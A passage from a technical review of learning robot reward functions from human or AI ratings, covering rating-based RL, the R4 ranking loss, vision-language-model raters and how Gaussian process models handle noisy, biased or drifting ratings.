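In White and colleagues' study, 20 people each spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. Seven taught a simulated cheetah to run, seven taught a swimmer to swim, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons a minute.

On the cheetah and the swimmer, ratings led to similar or better policies than the other kind of feedback. Both kinds could teach the backflip. Participants found giving ratings less demanding, although they liked the two methods equally.

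A rating with only two classes conveys at most one bit, the same as a comparison, so any advantage must have come from the larger number of answers or from their being absolute judgements. The study doesn't show whether people would benefit from a finer scale. The evidence that ratings produce better policies is also weak. One participant's ratings of the cheetah produced a very poor policy, and ratings lead most clearly when White and colleagues keep only the three best participants for each task.

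One of the researchers also rated the cheetah on scales of two to eight classes, with three runs for each scale. Scales of three to seven classes worked better than scales of two or eight. With a programmed rater, more classes improved the performance of a two-legged walker after 1,000 ratings but worsened that of a four-legged robot after 2,000.

The results also depend heavily on settings that the ratings don't determine. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested several of these settings with programmed raters. With six classes, the four-legged robot earned an average reward of 228 with k = 0.1 and 478 with k = 1, though individual runs varied widely. Replacing one function inside the network raised the cheetah's reward from 130 to almost 300. Rose and colleagues judged each setting by the true reward of the resulting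 policy, which is unknown when a person's ratings are the only guide. A Gaussian process has fewer settings, and they can be judged by its marginal likelihood, which needs only the ratings.

### Giving each rating a target value

Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, added regression to this method. They argue that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes, so that mistaking a 4 for a 3 gives the same loss as mistaking it for a 1. That is true of cross-entropy in general but not of this model, because the model's class probabilities depend on the predicted return. In the example above, with k = 30, if the person rates a clip good, the loss is 6.4 when the model predicts G = 0.5 (ok) and 16.8 when it predicts G = 0.2 (bad).

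What the regression does add is a fixed target for each rating. A clip of T steps with rating y, counted from 0, gets the target

log(1 + αTy),

with α = 0.5, and the network minimises the squared difference between its predicted return and this target. For a clip of 50 steps, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 3.26, 3.93 and 4.33. The step from the worst class to the next is almost five times as large as the one after it. Wu and colleagues chose the logarithm to keep training stable, and it has nothing to do with how far apart the rater considers the classes.

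The combined loss is

L_class / 2λ₁² + log λ₁ + L_reg / 2λ₂² + log λ₂,

where L_class is the cross-entropy, L_reg is the squared error, and the network learns the weights λ₁ and λ₂ along with the reward. For a given loss, the best λ² equals that loss, so the part that fits the ratings less well counts for less. Wu and colleagues describe the weights as uncertainty. However, λ₂² is a counterpart of the noise variance β, a single number for all clips, and it can't show which clip the robot should ask about.

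They tested the method on six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to walking on four legs. Despite the paper's title, a programmed rater supplied all the ratings, 2,000 for each setting. Over ten runs per setting, the combined loss consistently beat White and colleagues' method. With a suitable number of classes, it also beat PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained on the true reward. The learned reward may have been easier to optimise, but choosing the best of five numbers of classes after seeing the results also biases the comparison in its favour.

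### Using only the order of the ratings

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, avoid both boundaries and target values. Their method, R4, uses the ratings only to put trajectories in order:

1. The software draws one rated trajectory from each of the n classes.
2. The network predicts a reward for each time step, and the software adds these up to get a return for each trajectory, with slightly less weight on later steps.
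3. The software ranks the returns from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest. Ordinary ranks jump when two returns change places and otherwise stay constant, which gives the network no direction in which to improve. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually. Two nearly equal returns might get ranks of 0.4 and 0.6.
4. The loss is the average squared difference between the soft ranks and the ratings, (1/n) Σᵢ (rankᵢ − cᵢ)².
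5. The software averages this loss over 64 such draws and adjusts the network to reduce it.

Suppose three trajectories have ratings of 0, 1 and 2, and the network predicts returns of 5, 3 and 9. The exact ranks of these returns are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. Training lowers the first return and raises the second until their order reverses. With returns of 3, 5 and 9, the loss is zero.

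Kharyal and colleagues prove that the loss is complete and minimal. Both properties concern the reward functions that the network can represent and that give every higher-rated trajectory a higher return than every lower-rated one. Completeness means that all of these functions minimise the loss, so training never rules out the person's true reward. Minimality means that no other function minimises it. The loss therefore uses all the information in the order of the ratings, without requiring assumptions about the spacing between them.

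They show that White and colleagues' loss lacks this property, because it is lower at some positions within a class than at others. They describe this as a pull towards the centre of the class, which is roughly right for the middle classes. But the formula for Q makes the lowest class most probable at G = 0 and the highest at G = 1, so clips in those two classes move to the ends of the scale. The objection holds either way, since a rating of "good" doesn't specify where in the good class a clip belongs.

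The proof assumes that the person makes no rating errors and has a fixed reward function that the network can represent. It also assumes exact ranks, although a second version allows small errors in the ranks, up to about 0.41 of a rank with four classes. Even then, the guarantee covers only the rated trajectories. If grips of 4, 7 and 10 newtons have ratings of 0, 1 and 2, a function can fit all three perfectly and still predict an enormous reward at 20 newtons. A Gaussian process would return to its prior mean there, with a large standard deviation.

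The order also doesn't show how much better one trajectory is than another. Returns of 3, 5 and 900 give zero loss as well, so other parts of the training, such as a penalty on large rewards, have to determine the spacing between returns. R4 therefore gives up one of the advantages that Daniel and colleagues saw in ratings over comparisons. It still gets many comparisons from few ratings, because 100 ratings spread evenly over four classes order 3,750 pairs of trajectories.

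### How R4 performed

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with White and colleagues' loss on fixed sets of rated trajectories, then repeated the comparison with ratings from eight people, some of whom rated both tasks. The table gives the final reward and its standard deviation.

| Task | Rater | R4 | White and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm to a target) | Programmed | −19.9 ± 3.5 | −39.1 ± 13.0 |
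| Inverted double pendulum | Programmed | 9,212 ± 273 | 8,486 ± 1,240 |
| Half Cheetah | Programmed | 3,638 ± 1,116 | 1,746 ± 1,380 |
| Reacher | Seven people | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −44.6 ± 5.6 |
| Hopper (hop forward) | Six people | 1,410 ± 239 | 724 ± 364 |

With the programmed rater, final reward differed significantly only on Reacher (p = 0.04), although R4 learned significantly faster on the other two tasks. With human ratings, R4 was significantly better on both tasks (p < 0.006). Each reward model learned from just 100 ratings by one person. People chose their own scales of 4 to 12 classes and sometimes put only one clip in a class.

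This is the strongest evidence that R4 works with real ratings, but the conditions were favourable. The clips came from an agent that had trained on the true reward, so they already included good behaviour. A robot learning a new task has no such agent. The participants also read a description of which behaviours were better, and most had a background in computing or artificial intelligence.

A harder test started with an untrained agent and collected ratings as it learned. The test also included PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, which learn from comparisons. A programmed rater gave all the feedback. The table shows the average final reward over five runs.

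| Task | R4 | White and colleagues' method | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 has the highest average on five of the six tasks, but the paper overstates how certain this is. For the walking task, it reports p = 0.005 for the difference between R4 and QPA. With five runs per method and the spread between runs, the p-value should be about 0.4. The published figures fit a test that treated about 50 episodes per method as independent, even though many came from the same trained agent. The tests of learning speed appear to count runs rather than episodes. By the paper's own threshold,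 they show R4 learning faster than all four alternatives only on the humanoid, not on three tasks as the text claims.

The programmed rater also made distinctions that few people could make consistently from short clips. On the walking task, it began with 16 classes and separated rewards of 10, 20 and 30 on a scale that runs to 1,000.

Kharyal and colleagues also measured how well each learned reward ranked trajectories, where a score of 1 means perfect agreement with the true reward. For the running cheetah, R4's reward scored 0.60 and PEBBLE's scored 0.88, yet R4 produced the better policy, so, as with the pestle, a successful policy is weak evidence that the reward model is accurate.

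### Ratings from a vision-language model

A vision-language model can provide the ratings instead of a person. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate images of a robot's behaviour against a written description of the task. They then trained a separate reward network on the ratings.

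White and colleagues' method often failed on this data. Most early attempts are bad, so a training batch might contain only bad ratings, which makes it impossible to place the boundaries sensibly. The network then tended to predict "bad" for everything. Luu and colleagues made sure every batch contained all classes and gave rare classes more weight.

The vision-language model also gave some wrong ratings. Under cross-entropy, a wrong rating that the network considers very unlikely can produce a loss of almost any size and dominate training. Luu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the absolute error in the predicted probabilities, which never exceeds 2 per clip, and this change helped most. Four rating classes worked worse than two or three, probably because the ratings became less consistent.

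With these changes, the method outperformed the alternatives on six of seven groups of simulated tasks. It used 10,000 queries for object manipulation and 1,500 for household tasks. A real robot arm opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% when it learned from a simple success signal. But the arm learned from 50 recorded human demonstrations, so this result doesn't show that such ratings can guide a real robot's own trial and error.

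### What the Gaussian process did with fewer ratings

The table compares the amount of feedback in these experiments with the earlier ones.

| Experiment | Input to the reward model | Ratings | Rater | Choice of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel and colleagues, box | Fingertip forces | 6 to 27 | Person | Probability of improvement |
| Olsthoorn, two-joint arm | Mean positions, sometimes with variances | 25 to 59 | Person | Expected policy divergence |
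| White and colleagues, walker and quadruped | State and action at each step | 1,000 and 2,000 | Programmed | Disagreement between networks |
| Kharyal and colleagues, Reacher and Hopper | State and action at each step | 100 | Person | Random |
| Luu and colleagues, manipulation | Camera images | 10,000 | Vision-language model | Random |

The counts are only an indirect measure of efficiency, because the tasks differ and the networks were not given hand-chosen features. The quadruped's state has 78 numbers and its action has 12. A Gaussian process would have the same trouble with these 90 inputs as it had with the five-joint arm's 100 weights. The network therefore makes it possible to learn a reward for this robot without an engineer choosing features.

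The neural network approach also needs far more practice. White and colleagues trained each policy for 4 million time steps in simulation, while the real hand learned to lift the box in 150 grasps with the Gaussian process. If an engineer can name five informative forces, the Gaussian process requires much less practice from the robot and much less work from the rater.

The clearest disadvantage of using neural networks instead of a Gaussian process is in choosing queries. White and colleagues' software trains several networks on the same ratings and asks about the clip on which their predictions differ most. This is a reasonable substitute for a Gaussian process's variance, but the networks' predictions won't necessarily differ on unfamiliar behaviour. R4 averages the predictions of three networks and doesn't use the differences between them to choose queries during training. It takes a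 third of its queries from the trajectories with the highest predicted returns and the rest from the other trajectories.

Researchers are still working on better estimates of uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou, 2026) tracks uncertainty along a few directions in the network's parameter space, because tracking it for all the parameters would take too much computation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies a Laplace approximation to the roughly 512 parameters in the last layer of a language-model reward. Both methods learn from comparisons, but their ways of estimating uncertainty could be adapted to ratings.

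A more direct combination would fit a Gaussian process to features learned by a network. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a model, called a deep kernel, to predict how an environment responds to actions. Deep kernels can handle many inputs, but the standard version can become overconfident. With only a few dozen ratings, the network could easily learn features that separate the rated clips but are meaningless for other clips. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fitted a deep kernel to human scores of a robot, though a small one could easily have been missed.

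Ordinary Gaussian processes fitted to scores have become rare too, but they are still used in wearable robotics, where there are few settings to tune and each trial takes a person's time. Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, tuned three of the exoskeleton's control parameters. One Gaussian process learned from the wearer's comfort ratings and another from the energy the wearer used. The software then searched for settings where improving one measure would worsen the other. In validation trials, the predicted order of these settings was largely consistent with the wearers' results.

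Their model addresses several weaknesses of the original method. It subtracts the average score before fitting, combines the marginal likelihood with a prior on the noise variance, and can impose a minimum length scale, which would have prevented the problem with the two ratings in the worked example. But the inputs are control parameters, as in the bottle handover, so the ratings would be hard to reuse on a different device. The model also treats the comfort labels as evenly spaced numbers, although a wearer may feel a much larger difference between the lowest two levels than between the highest two.

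## How errors in the ratings change the fitted reward

Standard Gaussian process regression assumes that each rating has an independent Gaussian error with the same variance, β. It has no parameter for other mistakes people make, such as scoring generously or becoming stricter during a session.

### A less consistent rater

In the worked example, the person rated outcome 1 at −0.5 and outcome 2 at 0.8, with β = 0.1. Suppose a much less consistent person, with β = 1, gave the same ratings. The typical rating error is then as large as the reward's standard deviation before any ratings. K has 2 on the diagonal and 0.607 elsewhere, so K⁻¹r ≈ (−0.409, 0.524). The predicted reward for outcome 2 falls from 0.66 to 0.607 × (−0.409) + 0.524 ≈ 0.28, and its latent standard deviation rises from 0.29 to 0.67.

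| β | Prediction for outcome 1 | Prediction for outcome 2 | Prediction for outcome 2.5 | Latent standard deviation at outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.38 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| 1 | −0.09 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With β = 0, the model reproduces both ratings exactly and predicts an even higher reward for the unrated outcome 2.5. Larger values of β keep the predictions in the same order but move them closer to zero.

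With two rated outcomes, the predicted difference between them is a fixed fraction of the difference between their ratings:

(θ₀² − k) / (θ₀² − k + β),

where k is their kernel value. The latent difference has a prior variance of 2(θ₀² − k), the two errors add 2β, and the factor of 2 cancels. The table gives this fraction for θ₀ = 1.

| Distance between outcomes | β = 0.001 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
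| 0.2 length scales | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 1 length scale | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 3 length scales | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

With β = 0.1, the model treats most of the disagreement between scores for nearly identical grasps as noise, but keeps most of the difference between scores for very different grasps. This is appropriate if β roughly matches the noise in the ratings.

### Asking about the same outcome twice

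Another way to deal with noise is to ask for more than one rating of the same outcome. If the person rates it n times, the errors partly cancel, and the average rating r̄ has an error variance of β/n. The covariance of r̄ with the latent reward is θ₀², and the variance of r̄ is θ₀² + β/n. Conditioning multiplies r̄ by the ratio of the two, so the estimate is

θ₀² / (θ₀² + β/n) × r̄,

with a remaining variance of θ₀²β / (nθ₀² + β). If the average rating is 0.8 and θ₀ = β = 1, the estimate is 0.40 after one rating, 0.64 after four and 0.72 after nine. With β = 0.1, it is already 0.73 after one.

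Each repeat rating of a grasp uses up a rating that could have gone to a new one. Suppose the person gives twelve ratings, n for each of m grasps, and the robot then adopts the grasp with the highest average. If the grasps' latent rewards are independent standard normal draws and each rating adds an independent normal error with variance β, the expected latent reward of the chosen grasp is eₘ/√(1 + β/n), where eₘ is the expected maximum of m standard normal draws.

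| Typical rating error (√β) | 12 grasps, rated once | 6 grasps, rated twice | 4 grasps, rated three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1.55 | 1.24 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Asking for a rating of a new grasp is more useful than asking for a repeat rating until the typical rating error reaches about twice the standard deviation of the latent rewards. The programmed rater on the five-joint arm has an error of 20 points, so repeats would become more useful only once the standard deviation of the candidates' rewards fell to about 10 points, probably late in training. Even then, rating a very similar outcome would help almost as much as a repeat, because through the kernel each rating also informs the reward estimates for similar outcomes.

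Daniel and colleagues' restrictions on queries prevent the robot from asking for a second rating of the same behaviour. Expected policy divergence works without these restrictions, so a robot using it could ask again if a second rating might change the policy.

### Setting β too low or too high

If β is too low, the model fits rating errors as if they were real differences in quality. Suppose two grasps 0.2 length scales apart both deserve 0.8, but the person rates them 0.5 and 1.1. The model predicts a difference of 0.57 between them with β = 0.001, but only 0.10 with β = 0.1.

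Policy search then moves towards whichever grasp was overrated by chance. If a person rates ten equally good attempts with a typical error of 20 points, the highest rating will be about 31 points too high on average. REPS does not correct for this, because its weights depend only on how the predicted rewards compare with each other. Even when rating errors cause all the differences in a batch, REPS normally takes the largest step its limit allows.

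For the same reason, setting β too high affects REPS less than the shrunken predictions suggest. In the worked example, the predicted reward for outcome 2 lies 85% of the way from the prediction for outcome 1 to the prediction for outcome 2.5 when β = 0.1, and 87% of the way when β = 1. A batch of these three outcomes would produce almost the same policy update in both cases. A high β does more harm when a small change in force matters, because it removes differences between neighbouring outcomes first.

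Setting β too high does more harm to the choice of queries, because it can stop the queries altogether. With θ₀ = β = 1, even a threshold of 1.1 stops all queries if the test uses the latent standard deviation.

The ratings themselves give little help in choosing β. By the marginal likelihood, the two ratings in the example are only 1.2 times as probable with β = 0.1 as with β = 1. More ratings don't necessarily solve the problem. If the length scale is short compared with the gaps between the rated outcomes, all the kernel values between different outcomes are close to zero, and

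K ≈ (θ₀² + β)I.

The marginal likelihood then depends only on the sum θ₀² + β. A model with θ₀² = 1 and no noise therefore has almost the same marginal likelihood as one with θ₀² near zero and β = 1. The first model reproduces every score exactly, while the second treats the scores as almost entirely noise and predicts nearly zero everywhere.

Telling the two explanations apart requires ratings of outcomes close enough to have similar rewards, and the box trials had too few ratings to be likely to include many. Covering a low and a high value of each of the five fingertip forces would take 2⁵ = 32 ratings, more than the 6 to 27 that the robot requested. Policy search helps by concentrating later attempts in a smaller region, but the robot seldom requests ratings of outcomes whose rewards it can already predict well.

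Repeated ratings avoid the ambiguity, because no length scale can explain two different scores for the same outcome. The difference between two such scores has a variance of 2β, so half the average squared difference estimates β directly. A person could score six recorded rollouts twice, some time apart and in random order. The 95% confidence interval for the typical error would run from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate, which is narrow enough to distinguish an error of 20 points from one of 200. The estimate could also be the basis for a prior on β, like the one Janwani and colleagues use for their exoskeleton.

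### A generous rater

People who teach robots tend to give more positive rewards than negative ones. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse up or down. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, so its improvement doesn't fully explain the imbalance. Some said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. People may also have given up on negative rewards because the robot didn't visibly react to them.

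A person might rate every outcome too high by the same amount, such as by adding 1 to both ratings in the worked example. This raises the predicted rewards near the rated outcomes, but those far from them stay close to zero because the prior mean is zero.

| Ratings | Prior mean | Outcome 2 | Outcome 2.5 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.8 | Zero | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 and 1.8 | Zero | 1.60 | 1.55 | 0.26 |
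| 0.5 and 1.8 | Fitted | 1.67 | 1.88 | 1.31 |

The original ratings led the robot towards outcome 2.5, a slightly firmer grip than any the person had rated. With the generous ratings, the model predicts the highest reward for outcome 2, so the robot has less reason to try a firmer grip. The person ranks the two rated grasps in the same order in both cases.

Fitting the prior mean along with the reward restores the original order, as the last row shows. This also works for a rater who is consistently too strict. It doesn't help if the rater is generous only to failures, because this compresses the lower part of the scale and changes the shape of the reward.

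### Standards that change with the robot

Raters also change how they give feedback while the robot learns. Thomaz and colleagues expected people to give less feedback as the novelty wore off, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. Participants said they had realised at some point that their feedback was working. Although the instructions described the messages as feedback, 15 of the 18 participants also used them to tell Sophie what to pick up next, by rewarding the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf.

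In a follow-up also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal modified the agent to use guidance and reported significant improvements on several measures in a second user study. A rater has less opportunity to give guidance when scoring a whole grasp, but could still give a failed attempt a high score because the thumb had moved in the right direction. The Gaussian process would attribute that score to the fingertip forces of a failed grasp.

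People may also make a more serious error by scoring attempts relative to what the robot can currently do. Suppose a rater gives 200 to any grasp that is 200 points better than the recent average. An early grasp with a true reward of −300, when the average is −500, gets the same score as a late grasp with a true reward of 700, when the average is 500. The model then predicts equal rewards for two grasps whose true rewards differ by 1,000 points.

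A time effect can correct for such drift. Each rating becomes the sum of the latent reward, an offset for the session and an independent error. Two ratings from the same session then have an additional covariance τ², so the covariance matrix has entries

Kᵢⱼ = k(oᵢ, oⱼ) + τ² [same session] + β [i = j],

where a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Predictions of the latent reward use only k, so they leave out the offset. For gradual drift, a kernel over time replaces the session term, and a similar term for each person handles several raters with different standards.

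The offset is hard to estimate if the robot never returns to old outcomes, because its behaviour and the rater's standards change at the same time. Suppose grasp A gets a score of 0 in the first session. In the second, a better grasp B also gets 0, because the rater has become stricter by 0.5. With or without a session effect, the model predicts no difference between them. The robot then repeats A, which gets −0.5. With θ₀ = τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the model without a session effect averages the two scores for A and predicts that B is better by 0.24. The model with a session effect predicts 0.44, close to the true 0.5.

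Asking the rater to score a few rollouts again can therefore reveal drift in the rater's standard, but Daniel and colleagues' restriction on repeated queries rules this out. Showing the rater some earlier rollouts for reference, as Olsthoorn's rating window did, may also keep the standard steadier.

### Slips of the hand

Sometimes a person enters a completely wrong number. Under Gaussian noise, such a mistake changes the prediction in proportion to the mistake's size, without limit. If the person in the worked example enters −0.8 instead of 0.8, the prediction for outcome 2 drops from 0.66 to −0.73. Refitting the hyperparameters may then raise β, which reduces the weight of the correct ratings too.

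A Student-t distribution can replace the Gaussian distribution of errors. Its density for an error e is proportional to

(1 + e²/νs²)^(−(ν+1)/2),

where s sets the width and a small ν gives heavier tails, which make large errors less surprising. Beyond √ν times s, a larger error has less influence on the fit instead of more. Suppose a person scores one grasp 780, 800, 820 and, by mistake, −800. The average is 400. With ν = 4, s = 20 and little prior information, the best-fitting reward under the Student-t distribution is still about 800.

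This works because three ratings disagree with the fourth. If the only ratings were 800 and −800, either could be the mistake, and the posterior distribution could have two peaks. The posterior is no longer Gaussian, so the software has to approximate it, and the approximation may be centred on the wrong peak. When six ratings are spread over a five-dimensional space of forces, most have no close neighbours to check them against.

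A robust model may also discount a correct rating of a rare success. When a robot first lifts the box, the rating of 900 will stand out among scores of −800 for similar failed attempts, just as a rating entered by mistake would. Discarding it would remove the most useful rating so far. It seems safer to ask the person to confirm any score far from the model's prediction, since one more click is less of a problem than keeping a wrong rating or discarding a correct one.

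### Scores that are harder to give

The size of the error may also vary with the outcome. In Kupcsik and colleagues' bottle-handover experiment, people chose which handovers to score, and they mostly scored the very good and very bad ones. Scores for mediocre handovers, which are harder to judge, would probably have been noisier. If so, the noise variance fitted to the voluntary scores would be too low for a system that requires a rating every time.

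A single β averages over ratings that differ in precision. Suppose half the ratings are of clear cases, with a typical error of 20 points, and half are of mediocre grasps, with a typical error of 200. Averaging the variances gives a typical error of 142. With λ = 3, the robot then asks for a rating only when the standard deviation of the latent reward, excluding rating noise, is above 426 points. The threshold should be 60 points for clear cases, because the person can rate them precisely, and 600 for mediocre grasps.

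The model can use a different noise variance for each outcome by replacing βI with a diagonal matrix of values β(oᵢ). A second Gaussian process usually predicts the logarithm of β(o), which keeps the variance positive. But this process needs its own length scale and enough ratings to learn which outcomes the same person rates inconsistently, and even one constant β is hard to estimate from a few ratings. A simpler option is to let the rater mark a score as unsure, then fit one variance for the unsure scores and another for the rest.

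### The ends of the scale

When a rating scale stops at 1000, errors lower the average score of grasps near the top. Suppose a grasp deserves exactly 1000, the rater's impression of it has a typical error of 100, and the rater gives 1000 whenever the impression is above the limit. The average score is then 960. A grasp that deserves 900 gets 892 on average, so the average scores differ by 68 points instead of 100.

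A rater who gives 1000 too early causes a bigger problem, because the rating bar stops at 1000 and a better grasp later can't be rated higher. The programmed rater for the five-joint arm had no such limit. It added noise to a reward of up to 1000, so about half its scores for a perfect reach would have been above 1000.

The model can treat a score at the upper limit of 1000 as a lower bound instead of an exact value. The likelihood of that score is then Φ((f − 1000)/√β), the probability that the score would have been at least 1000 if the scale had no limit. The model can then predict more than 1000 for an outstanding grasp. Wilde and colleagues use the same idea for their comparison slider. They take a slider pushed all the way to one side to mean only that the difference in reward is at least as large as some threshold, which they estimate for each person.

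Ordinal regression, which Chu and Ghahramani developed for Gaussian processes in 2005, applies this reasoning to the whole scale. It assumes that the person forms a noisy impression of the latent reward and chooses a label according to the boundaries it falls between. With boundaries b₀ = −∞ < b₁ < … < b_J = ∞ and error σ, the probability of label j is

Φ((bⱼ − f)/σ) − Φ((bⱼ₋₁ − f)/σ).

Suppose the labels are "bad", "ok" and "good", with boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5 and σ = 0.32. An outcome with a latent reward of 0.66 is labelled "good" with probability 0.69 and "ok" with probability 0.31. If the latent reward is 2, the label is almost certainly "good". Ordinary regression with "good" coded as 1 would treat the difference between 2 and 1 as an error of about three standard deviations and lower the predicted reward.

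Fitting the boundaries also removes the assumption that labels are evenly spaced, which matters for raters who rarely use the extremes. But every boundary is another parameter, and six ratings are not enough to estimate the boundaries of labels that the person never used. A scale from −1000 to 1000 would first have to be divided into a few classes. Ordinal regression also doesn't correct for drift, because it assumes the boundaries stay fixed, and they move when a rater becomes stricter.

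### How large the errors really are

Daniel and colleagues write that people rate actions with considerable noise, citing work by Thomaz and Breazeal and by Cakmak and Thomaz. The 2006 cake-baking study is good evidence of bias and changing behaviour, but it did not measure how consistently someone scores the same attempt. Neither paper on active reward learning reports a repeated rating of the same rollout.

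The programmed rater's error of 20 points is small for a person who can distinguish only 3 to 15 levels, the range Miller gives. If a scale from 0 to 1000 is divided into 15 equal levels, each is 67 points wide, and rounding to the middle of a level produces a typical error of 67/√12 ≈ 19 points. With three levels, the typical error is 96 points. An error of 20 is therefore what to expect from a person at the top of Miller's range who makes no other mistakes.

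Wilde and colleagues' slider noise of 0.35 suggests a much larger error. They tried noise levels from 0.05 to 1, and 0.35 best predicted the answers they had held back. The estimate comes from only three people, who each answered 30 random questions. A noise level of 0.35 is 17.5% of the slider's length, which would be 175 points on a scale from 0 to 1000. A person with that error would have to score a rollout about 77 times for the average to match the precision of one programmed rating.

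The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the slider measures a difference between two trajectories, and Wilde and colleagues suspect that Gaussian noise is the wrong model. But the gap is still large enough to matter. When they raised the noise in their driving simulation from 0.1 to 0.3, every method learned less well, although the slider still did better than the three-way choice.

Daniel and colleagues varied the query threshold on the five-joint arm but report no runs with a larger rating error. Their results therefore show that the method tolerates small, independent errors of constant size, which is the case the Gaussian process assumes. The sudden changes they describe the approach as robust to are changes in the environment, such as the broken thumb joint, not in the rater. The human ratings in their experiments probably contained other kinds of error, and the robots still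 learned, but the researchers gave those ratings themselves. The other cases could easily be tested on the same simulated arm, using a programmed rater that becomes stricter, sometimes reverses a score or never gives a score above 1000.
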